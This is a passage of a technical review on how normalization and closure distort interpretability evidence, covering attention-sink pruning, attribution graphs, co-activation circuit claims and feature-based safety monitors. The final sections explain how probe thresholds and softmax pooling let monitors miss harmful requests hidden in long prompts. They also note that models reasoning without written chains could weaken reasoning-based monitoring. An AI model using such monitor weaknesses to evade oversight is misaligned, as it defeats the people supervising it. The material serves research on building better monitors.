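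|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 187, 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 39, 309 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 112 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 30, 35 |
| GPT-2 | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106 | 105 | 314, 171 |
| Pythia-410M | 32.4 | 75.2 | 136 | 195 | 69, 71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 378 | 54, 47 |

On Llama-3.2-1B, removing heads by a ranking that kept the sink was much worse than removing them at random, possibly because the sink makes all heads look alike. If every head gives the sink at least 0.8 of its weight, all cosine similarities between heads exceed 0.94 and all Jensen–Shannon divergences are below 0.14, so the ranking depends on tiny differences.

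Dropping the sink reduced the perplexity from 2,094 to about 70. Replacing Jensen–Shannon divergence with the log-ratio distance reduced it further to about 64, but this difference is within the variation between runs. The log-ratio distance with the sink kept gave 2,480. The improvement on this model therefore came almost entirely from dropping the sink, which requires no compositional data analysis. On Llama-3.2-3B, Jensen–Shannon divergence without the sink was clearly better than the log-ratio distance. When the study also removed 10% and 30% of heads, choosing heads at random did better than choosing them by the log-ratio distance without the sink in 15 of 30 comparisons.

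Log-ratios looked better under a procedure closer to normal practice, which compared heads only within the same layer and kept one head of each similar pair. With the sink dropped, the log-ratio distance then gave the lowest perplexity on both Llama models and Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Same-layer procedure | Jensen–Shannon, sink kept | Jensen–Shannon, sink dropped | Log-ratio, sink dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
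| Llama-3.2-1B | 617 | 2,642 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,733 | 24.1 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.3 | 28.4 | 26.9 |
| GPT-2 | 70.6 | 268 | 449 |

The log-ratio distance clearly outperforms Jensen–Shannon divergence without the sink only on Llama-3.2-1B, and it does much worse on GPT-2. It also chose rather different heads when the researchers resampled the data, even on models where the resulting perplexity was stable.

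### When the sink carries information

Dropping the sink raised Pythia-1.4B's perplexity after pruning from 33 to 593. On GPT-2 and all five Pythia models, Jensen–Shannon divergence with the sink kept, under one procedure or the other, gave the lowest perplexity among the main methods.

Papamichalis and Ruane found that variation in sink weight between heads was a better guide than average sink weight to whether keeping the sink helped or hurt in the nine language models. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B both have an average sink weight of 0.68, but keeping the sink helps on GPT-2 and hurts on Qwen. The sink can mark different types of head if some have a large sink and others a small one, but it gives little information about how heads differ if they all have nearly the same sink weight. Dropping the sink was better when the coefficient of variation of its weight across heads was at most 0.36, and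 keeping it was better when the coefficient was at least 0.42.

They then fixed this rule and tried it on three new models:

| Model | Coefficient of variation | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.51 | Keep the sink | Correct |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.42, on the boundary | None | Keeping the sink was better |
| OPT-125M | 0.28 | Drop the sink | Wrong |

For OPT-125M, the same-layer procedure with the sink kept gave the best result, and removing 20% of the heads did little damage under any method. The rule has now produced one correct prediction and one wrong one, so it describes the original nine models but is not yet reliable for new ones.

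Sink weight can also be a useful pruning criterion by itself. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the heads with the largest sink weights. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, the average accuracy of Gemma-3-4B on eight tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%, compared with 59.4% and 54.3% under two standard pruning methods. On Llama-3.1-8B at 25%, the method again preserved accuracy best, but one of the standard methods raised perplexity less.

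This success is hard to reconcile with the failure on Llama-3.2-1B. Heads that give nearly all their weight to the sink also have small Jensen–Shannon divergences from one another, so keeping the sink should have selected many of the heads that Sok and colleagues found expendable. They protected the first and last layers from pruning, which may explain part of the difference.

### Which tokens to drop

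An analyst who drops the sink has to decide which tokens belong to it. Ruscio and colleagues found a single dominant token in Llama and Gemma models, sinks at both ends of the text in BERT, and several smaller sinks in Qwen 2.5, each with 10–15% of the weight. But Papamichalis and Ruane measured an average weight of 0.68 on the first token in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the findings conflict on whether removing one token is enough for that model.

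The choice of which tokens to drop affects the results of every method. When Papamichalis and Ruane dropped the first four tokens instead of only the first, 1–21% of the Jensen–Shannon verdicts and 1–18% of the log-ratio verdicts reversed, so log-ratios were only slightly less sensitive to the choice. The ratio of any two remaining tokens stays the same, but the log-ratio distance combines the ratios of all the remaining tokens, so it changes when tokens are removed.

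Log-ratio distances have a clearer advantage when heads differ only in an overall temperature. Papamichalis and Ruane multiplied the logarithms of the content weights by factors from 0.5 to 2 and repeated the pruning selection. The selections based on log-ratio distance stayed the same, as is mathematically guaranteed, while those based on Jensen–Shannon divergence lost up to 38% of their original heads. This stability is useful if the analyst regards temperature as a nuisance, but a head's sharpness may be part of what it does.

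### Correlations and longer texts

The closure effects from earlier sections also apply to the weights of individual tokens, although Papamichalis and Ruane did not measure correlations between those weights. Suppose that a head gives the sink a weight of 0.6 on half of the positions it reads from and 0.9 on the other half. It divides the rest among 63 content tokens, whose shares of the rest are equally variable, unrelated to the sink's weight and constrained only by their total. If these shares have a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the weights of any two content tokens correlate at about +0.51, because a larger sink weight reduces both. Dropping the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 changes the correlation to −0.016. These figures follow from the assumptions, but a researcher with stored attention weights could easily measure the change in a real head.

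The length of the text has a similar effect on the size of the weights. Hilton-Jones, Norman and Zhu (2026), in *Modelling Attention with Aitchison Geometry*, study whether a model can still distinguish important tokens in long inputs, where every weight tends to be small. They compare the weights with one another instead of looking at their absolute size. Take two tokens with scores of 3 and 1, and let all other tokens have a score of 0:

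| Tokens in total | Weight of the two tokens | Difference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.166, 0.023 | 0.144 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020, 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 2 |

The difference between the weights almost disappears in the longer text, but their ratio stays the same. Hilton-Jones and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, a longer input alone does not make such relative differences vanish. For less ideal conditions, they calculate how strongly the scores must be adjusted for the model to make clear choices. Papamichalis and Ruane credit them with independently deriving the effect of temperature on log-ratios described earlier. The work supports using log-ratios to measure how a head weights tokens relative to each other, but it does not address whether to keep the sink when comparing heads.

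## Consequences for circuit claims

A circuit claim is a claim that one feature drives or suppresses another inside a model. Researchers support these claims with co-activation statistics, the weights that connect features, and interventions, in which they change one feature and record the effect on others. Normalizing features to a fixed total can make all three kinds of evidence misleading. An unchanged connection can look weaker, and a feature can rise after an intervention only because another feature was removed.

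### From rare co-activation to inhibition

Suppose features A and B almost never fire together, and a researcher concludes that A inhibits B. The conclusion depends on five premises:

1. A and B fire together less often than unrelated features would under the same constraints.
2. When B is silent, the model is not representing B's concept.
3. The text gives A and B opportunities to occur together.
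4. The model computes A before B.
5. Without A, B would be more active.

The null models described earlier can test the first premise, which the Feature Rivalry study did not do.

A silent feature is weak evidence that a concept is absent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of the SAE features whose directions closely matched a true feature never fired when that true feature was present, compared with 77% in a degraded SAE. Encoders can also make features exclude one another, as matching pursuit does. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes another encoder in which overlapping features suppress one another. In such cases, A may really inhibit B, but within the SAE rather than in the model being studied.

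Two features may also fail to fire together because their concepts don't appear together in the text, as with French and German. A researcher can check this by writing prompts that combine the two concepts. If both features fire on these prompts, the original text explains why they didn't fire together before.

Two features from one SAE on the same token are computed from the same vector, so neither can be an input to the other. This rules out many circuit claims. Any suppression in the model must have happened before that vector was computed. Co-activation statistics also don't indicate direction, because phi is the same whether A inhibits B, B inhibits A, or a third feature affects both.

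To claim that A inhibits B is to claim that B would be more active without A, and only an intervention tests this directly. Rare co-activation is still a reasonable lead, because real inhibition produces it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a case in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. They found it by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining the features active in either, not by counting co-activations.

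### Attribution graphs

The main method in *Circuit Tracing* is the attribution graph, a map of how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces the output of the model's feed-forward layers from their input. Its features follow the JumpReLU rule, so the number of active features is not fixed. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from source s to target t is the source's activation times the weight between the two:

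edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

Ameisen and colleagues hold attention weights and normalization divisors fixed at their values on the prompt. The edges into a feature then add up to its value before the JumpReLU threshold.

These raw edges can be negative and have no fixed total. The constraint enters when the researchers measure influence along indirect paths. They replace each edge with its absolute value, or set negative edges to zero, and divide the edges into each node by their sum. Each node's inputs thus become a composition. Here is what happens to three inputs when only the first one grows:

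| Input | Raw edge before | Raw edge after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The second and third inputs contribute as much as before, but their shares fall by more than a third. The shares correctly describe how much of the target each input supplies, so removing the second input would lower the target's value by 30% before the change and by 19% after it. But a smaller share does not mean the connection has weakened. If the two cases came from two prompts, a researcher who compared only influence scores could wrongly conclude that the first input suppresses the other two.

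Absolute values also hide inhibition. Suppose a target has inputs of 10, −8 and 1, which add up to 3. The shares are 0.53, 0.42 and 0.05, which don't show that the second input is inhibitory. Removing that input would raise the target from 3 to 11, while removing the first would lower it only from 3 to 0. Setting negative edges to zero instead would give the inhibitory input a share of zero. A claim about suppression should therefore cite the raw edges.

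To compute influence, let M be the matrix of shares and I the identity matrix. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths:

influence = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Suppose 0.7 of an output's input comes from feature P and 0.3 from feature Q. Half of P's input comes from a token and half from an error node, while all of Q's input comes from the token. The token's influence on the output is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, and the error node's is 0.35.

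The total influence of the tokens and the total influence of the error nodes always add up to one, because every path back from an output ends at a token or an error node. A token's influence therefore depends on how well the transcoder works. On one prompt, with the same language model, the tokens had a combined influence of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

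Shares also determine which nodes a reader of the graph sees. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones, up to about 80% of the total influence. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes. Suppose four features feed an output directly, with edges of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first two make up 70% of the total, and the third would bring it to 90%, so only the first two stay. If the first edge grows to 14, it makes up 70% alone, and the second would bring the total to 85%. The second feature therefore disappears from the graph, although its edge is still 3.

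Other researchers use similar rules. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the features that explain 80% of the effect on the output, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a default of 95%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides each edge by the target neuron's total attribution. But *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes edges whose raw size is below a fixed cut-off. This treats an edge of size 3 the same way regardless of the other edges, but it keeps more edges wherever activations are larger overall.

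Ameisen and colleagues checked their influence scores by ablating features (setting them to zero) on 20 prompts. The influence of a source on a target had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the relative change in the target's activation. This is good evidence that influence identifies which features matter to which others, but it is little evidence about suppression, because both quantities are unsigned. The researchers also warn that direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is fixed, since the ablation repeats the calculation that defined the edge. The test is therefore informative mainly about whether effects continue through further features. Because it measures each change relative to the target's original activation, it supports using shares to estimate how much of a target's activation a source supplies, but it does not show that shares are comparable between prompts.

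### Global weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt. For a more general picture, Ameisen and colleagues compute a virtual weight V between a source feature i and a target feature j, which is the inner product of the source's decoder directions and the target's encoder direction. It exists for every pair with the source in an earlier layer, including pairs that never fire together. The researchers call such unused connections interference, and they filter them out by multiplying V by a co-activation statistic. They propose two versions, expected residual attribution (ERA) and a target-weighted form (TWERA):

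ERA = E[1(aⱼ > 0) · aᵢ] · V

TWERA = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) · V

E is the average over tokens, and 1(aⱼ > 0) equals 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. ERA is the average strength of the direct connection. TWERA gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active.

Ranking by TWERA made an example feature's connections much easier to interpret. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many pairs with extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values, so co-activation largely determined their rank.

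The two factors may not be independent evidence either. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The autoencoders arranged words by how they occur together, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". If language models do the same, features that often co-occur will tend to have positive inner products for that reason alone, and multiplying by co-activation will count their co-occurrence twice. The size of this effect in a language model is unknown, because the autoencoders were small and had all features in one space, whereas virtual weights connect different layers.

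Ameisen and colleagues also note that TWERA handles inhibition badly. The formula explains why. Suppose V is −5, the source has an activation of 2 on a tenth of all tokens, and the target has an activation of 1 on a tenth of the tokens where the source is silent:

| How often the target fires when the source is active | TWERA |
|---|---|
| 10%, no suppression | −1.0 |
| 5%, partial suppression | −0.53 |
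| Never, complete suppression | 0 |

The more strongly the source suppresses the target, the weaker the connection looks, and complete suppression gives zero, the same value as interference. Rare features can also give zero by chance. Ameisen and colleagues looked for unused weights in about 150 million tokens. By the earlier rule of 3/(pq) tokens, that sample is too small for a count of zero to mean much when both features fire on fewer than about one token in 7,000.

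They compute these statistics from raw activations, and normalizing first would change the results. Take the independent features a, b and S from the earlier example, and give both of a's connections the same virtual weight:

| Connection | TWERA, raw activations | TWERA, shares | TWERA if the shares were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to b | 5V | 0.212V | 0.149V |
| a to S | 5V | 0.121V | 0.149V |

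Closure inflates the link from a to b by 42% and reduces the link from a to S by 19%, so two equal links differ by a factor of almost 1.8. ERA avoids this here because it uses only whether the target is active, and it gives 0.149V for both links.

Raw activations have a milder problem. If a shared magnitude with a coefficient of variation of 0.5 multiplies otherwise independent features, every TWERA value rises by 25%, but the order of the connections stays the same.

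### Modules built from co-activation

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built circuits from correlations between feature activations. They ran short prompts through Gemma 2 2B with a JumpReLU SAE at each layer and kept every feature among the five strongest on any token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations had a Pearson correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text and treated each remaining connected group as a candidate module.

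These are correlations between raw activations, so closure does not create them. The small number of tokens is a bigger concern. The prompt about capital cities contains three completed examples and one unfinished sentence, about 32 words and punctuation marks. A feature for China may fire on only one of them. If two features fire only on "China", their correlation is 1, regardless of how strongly each one fires. For features this sparse, the threshold of 0.9 mainly selects pairs that fire on the same token. If 50 features in each of two adjacent layers fired on one random token each, about 78 of the 2,500 pairs would have a correlation of 1 by chance.

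Features in adjacent layers can also correlate because SAEs on both layers detect the same information. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and passes the result on. A chain of correlated features may therefore be a single concept that the model carries forward, with no feature causing the next.

Deng and colleagues then tested the modules by intervention. To make the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria, they set the features of the China module to zero and amplified those of the Nigeria module. They did the same for relations, such as "capital city" and "language", and for both together:

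| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The success rates for countries and translation are strong evidence that these modules carry the information their labels suggest, especially because the test prompts were worded differently from those used to find the modules. The verb modules were less specific, since removing them lowered accuracy on country questions from 100% to 73%.

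These interventions don't test the links inside a module, because they change all its features together. To test a link, a researcher would ablate one feature and record the activation of the linked feature in the next layer.

It is also unclear how much the correlations contributed to the success rates. Using only the most influential feature gave success rates of 83%, 83% and 75% on country facts. Whole modules did 10 to 15 points better, but they are larger interventions. A fairer comparison would use an equally large group of features that fire on the same token without meeting the correlation threshold. Deng and colleagues also chose among the candidate modules by hand, partly based on their effect on the output, so the success rates reflect that selection too.

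### What interventions settle

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared observed associations with the effects of interventions on a model's confidence in its answer. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Among ablations that had an effect, predictions from the model's gradient had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear regression of the output on the feature.

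The regression used each feature's value at the last token, so it predicted no effect for a feature that never fires there. Because the study counted such predictions as wrong, the lower figure does not mean that associations usually point the wrong way.

A feature can predict a model's output perfectly without affecting it. In an example from the paper, two features always have the same value and the output depends only on the second, so changing the first alone has no effect. From ordinary text, we can observe a model's response only to the combinations of features that occur in that text. Guo and colleagues prove that two response functions can agree on all the observed data and still differ under an intervention that creates a new combination. No statistic computed from the observations can distinguish them, so replacing correlations with log-ratios does not help.

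Gradients describe the effects of small changes, so they are less reliable for large ones. In the steering tests, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's vector. Gradient predictions usually had the right sign up to the feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that level, most were off by more than half.

The choice of SAE can affect causal measures too. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared 20 SAEs using a gradient-based measure of causal importance. In three designs without a fixed number of active features, rarely firing features were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In TopK SAEs, the correlation was +0.74. The paper attributes this reversal to the TopK rule, which ties how often a feature fires to its average strength.

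### Controls for displacement

When features compete for a total, removing one raises others even if it had no particular relation to them. Suppose an attention head gives tokens A and C weights of 0.3 each, and tokens B and D weights of 0.2 each:

| Intervention | Weight of B | log(B/D) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 |
| Remove C | 0.29 | 0 |
| Remove A, if A is unrelated to B | 0.29 | 0 |
| Remove A, if A had lowered B's score by 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

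Suppose features A and B have normalized weights of 0.30 and 0.20. Removing A raises B's weight by 43%, to 0.29, even if the two are unrelated, because the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Removing A therefore supports the claim that A inhibits B only if B's weight rises above 0.29. Removing C, an unrelated feature with the same weight as A, provides a control by showing how much B rises from rescaling alone. The change in the log-ratio of B to another feature, D, when A is removed gives the same answer without a control, provided that A does not affect D.

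Experiments on TopK features need the same control. If k is 2 and three features have values of 5, 4.9 and 4, removing either of the larger two activates the third. The third feature's value before TopK stays at 4, so recording it would show that the removed feature had been keeping the third out of the top two, not lowering its value.

The problem appears in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026). Kendiukhov ablated features in Geneformer and scGPT, which model gene activity in single cells, and recorded the changes in later layers using TopK SAEs with k = 32. In the main Geneformer experiment, 80% of the significant effects were decreases. Kendiukhov calls these inhibitory, although a decrease after ablation means that the source normally supports the target. He interprets the other 20%, which were increases,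 as disinhibition, meaning that the source had been suppressing those features.

TopK makes some increases unavoidable, because whenever an ablation pushes a feature out of the top 32, another enters and its activation rises from zero. Kendiukhov counted an effect only if it went in the same direction in more than 70% of cells, which should exclude most random replacements, but a feature that regularly ranks just below the cut-off could still pass this test. An increase in a feature that was active before and after the ablation would be better evidence, because TopK does not change the activations of the features it keeps. The study does not separate the two kinds of increase, so the amount of displacement is unknown.

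Kendiukhov also compared the ablation results with co-activation. Between 91% and 95% of the features that responded to ablations also appeared in a network built from PMI, and the paper takes this as validation of both methods. But that network includes almost all of the 4,608 features in each layer:

| Layers | Features in the PMI network | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap found |
|---|---|---|---|
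| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

A random set of features would have overlapped almost as much, so the comparison provides almost no evidence that co-activation tracks causal effects.

A control also has to match the size of the intervention. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two sensible baselines. One suppresses a random feature, and the other passes the model's vector through the SAE without suppressing anything. Suppressing a random feature that happens to be inactive would free no part of the total, so a control for displacement has to suppress an active one. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) reports that matching interventions by the length of the change can lead to different conclusions than matching them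 by their effect on the output, so "equal size" needs a definition. For displacement, the control should free as much of the total as the original intervention does. This means suppressing an equal weight under softmax and an equal number of active features under TopK.

### Attention scores before softmax

Analysts of attention can avoid the constraint by explaining the scores that enter softmax. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with SAE features. A head's score depends on the model's vector at the position that is reading, x_q, and at the position it reads from, x_k:

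z = x_qᵀ W x_k

W is a matrix of learned weights. Replacing each vector with its SAE reconstruction and multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features, plus terms for constants and errors:

z = Σ aᵢaⱼ(dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + …

The terms add up to the score, but their total is not fixed. If one feature's activation rises, the terms that do not contain it stay the same.

In one example, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. Pairing yellow and banana features raises the scores of the matching heads and lowers those of the mismatch heads. When the researchers weakened a yellow feature and added a red one in the input to these heads, the matching heads attended less to "banana", the mismatch heads attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Softmax competition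 cannot explain these opposite changes, because each head's attention is normalized separately.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a position's score does not fully explain its weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Log-ratios partly solve this problem. The log-ratio of two weights equals the difference between their scores, so an analyst can subtract one position's terms from the other's. Suppose name features contribute 2 to the score of "Sally" and 0.5 to the score of another word, and a constant contributes 3 to both. The constant cancels, leaving a difference of 1.5, so "Sally" receives about 4.5 times as much weight as the other word, entirely because of the name features. The analyst still has to choose which competing positions to examine, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important ones.

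Besides competition between positions, compensation between heads may complicate circuit claims. In a prompt where Haiku normally repeats the name "Sally" after "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues had to change the input to about 3–10% of the heads to stop the repetition. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that other heads normally compensate for the ones they changed. If so, an ablation with no visible effect is weak evidence that a head or feature plays no part in a circuit.

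## Consequences for feature-based monitors

A feature-based monitor computes a score from a model's internal activations and flags the input or output if the score passes a threshold. It has to classify each input as it arrives, whereas a researcher who doubts a circuit claim can run another experiment. The monitor's features may be SAE features, single neurons or directions in the model's vector space. Most monitors score each token and pool the token scores into this final score. In published monitors, the constraint that values sum to a fixed total usually comes from the pooling, not the features.

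### Which monitors use shares

The most common monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes read the model's vector without dividing it by a total. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) describes probes trained to find conversations that could lead to serious harm, and they also read the vector without dividing it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that runs probes on live traffic and also passes them raw activations.

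Other monitors rescale each feature by a constant. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) standardizes the inputs of its logistic-regression probes to a mean of zero and a variance of one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* also standardizes SAE features to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides each SAE feature by its root mean square on the training data to detect harmful prompts. These constants are the same for every input, so a rise in one feature does not change the others and closure does not arise.

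*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor closest to using shares. The monitor detects when a model calls a tool unnecessarily, fails to call one or gives it wrong arguments. For each neuron, it divides the length of the vector that the neuron adds to its layer's output by the length of the whole output on the same token, keeping the sign of the neuron's activation. As with the rescaled SAE inputs described earlier, a neuron's value can therefore fall because other neurons make the output longer, even if the neuron itself adds the same vector.

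These values don't have to sum to one, and a value can exceed one when neurons cancel each other, so the closure identity does not apply exactly. Ke and colleagues report that the monitor detects unnecessary and missing calls with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on held-out prompts. Dividing by a constant for each layer would also put neurons from different layers on a similar scale, without making each value depend on the other neurons.

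*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a TopK SAE to detect inputs unlike the training data. TopK fixes the number of active features, so such a detector cannot use an unusually low or high count as a warning sign.

None of these monitors divides SAE features by their sum, and neither does the score Harshavardhan used to predict correct answers. The effects of feature shares described below are therefore derived rather than measured, but they matter to anyone who builds a monitor on shares. The evidence on pooling does come from measurements.

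### Monitors in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also reports that tools for translating activations into text are the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

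*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool in which one copy of the model describes an activation in words and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description. The method produces no feature shares or weights for them, so it avoids the problems with both. Conventional probes also remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) mentions using SAE features as probes to monitor transcripts.

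Evidence on how well any of these methods work is still limited. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### Thresholds on shares

Suppose a monitor flags an input when a malware feature accounts for more than 8% of total activation. A raw activation of 5 is 10% of a total of 50 but 5% of a total of 100, so the monitor flags the first input and not the second, although the feature is equally active in both. If the other features' activations add up to R, the malware feature needs a raw activation above 0.08R/0.92 to trigger a flag. This threshold is 3.9 when R is 45 and 8.3 when R is 95.

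Calibrating the threshold helps only while the total's distribution stays the same as during calibration. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* sets its threshold so that at most 5% of harmless validation prompts exceed it. Suppose a monitor applied a 5% threshold to the share of a small feature, and the logarithm of that share was normally distributed on harmless prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. If unrelated features later weakened and the total fell by 30% on each prompt, the share would rise by 43%, and the false-positive rate would go from 5% to about 18%. If the total rose by 43% instead, the false-positive rate would drop to about 1%, but the monitor would also miss more harmful inputs.

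The total can also depend on which SAE the builder trained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction because of a few extremely large activations. Each SAE they trained reconstructed that direction from a different set of features. On average, 47 of an SAE's 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

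Delisle and Tan did not measure shares, but the geometry suggests that a feature's share would depend on how the SAE splits the rest of the vector. One SAE can rebuild a vector of length 100 with one feature at 100, and another can use two perpendicular features at 71 each. A third feature with an activation of 10 then has a share of 9.1% in the first SAE and 6.6% in the second. A threshold of 8% would flag it only in the first, although both SAEs describe the same vector.

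### Pooling over tokens

Monitors that avoid shares of features often use shares of tokens. An attention probe gives each token j an attention score zⱼ and a value vⱼ, and it computes a weighted average:

score = Σ pⱼvⱼ

The weights p are the softmax of the attention scores. They sum to one over the text, so softmax pooling is a closure over positions. Suppose one token has an attention score 5 above the rest and a value of 4, while every other token has a value of −1. The monitor flags scores above zero:

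| Tokens in the text | Weight of the important token | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | −0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | −1.00 |

The probe flags only the shortest text. To keep a weight of 0.60 among 10,000 tokens, the token would need an attention score 9.6 above the rest. Averaging all tokens equally dilutes the signal even more, because each token has a weight of 0.01 in the shortest text.

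Lengthening a text does not dilute the relevant content if that content grows in proportion. If 1% of all tokens have the higher attention score, their combined weight is 0.60 at any length. Softmax pooling should therefore detect a property of the whole text but miss a single harmful request inside a long one.

Kramár and colleagues tested the second case on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made long prompts by adding code repositories to ordinary coding questions and to harmful requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Most of the probes saw only short prompts in training, and the researchers set all the thresholds on short prompts:

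| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False positives on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum, trained as an attention probe | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
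| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The attention probe's miss rate rose from 10% to 88%. In describing the probe designs, Kramár and colleagues write that softmax weighting causes "overtriggering on long contexts", but in their results this probe's errors on long prompts were all misses. They also mention dilution of the signal, which fits the results.

Dilution may not be the only cause of the misses. The model's vectors could also change in very long prompts, and error rates alone can't separate the two effects. The fixed threshold probably contributed as well. There were no false positives on long prompts, so a lower threshold for them might have caught more attacks. Training on long prompts cut the misses to 1.3%, so softmax doesn't make the failure inevitable, but this training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

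Kramár and colleagues propose MultiMax, which replaces each weighted average with the highest value on any token. Extra text cannot dilute the signal because it cannot lower a maximum, but it can raise one, which explains the false positives. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of a false positive, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true increase would be smaller.

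For further tests, the researchers selected a compromise: a probe that computes softmax averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one. The weights sum to one only within a window, so a token scoring 5 above its neighbours has a weight of 0.94, however long the prompt is. Without training on long prompts, this probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and had a false-positive rate of 1.2%.

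Averaging over all tokens sometimes works better than taking a maximum, as it did overall for probes on the conversations that McKenzie and colleagues studied. They explain that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. In that case, averaging should not dilute the signal. Even so, their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, so they recommend using probes as a first filter before a check that uses more compute.

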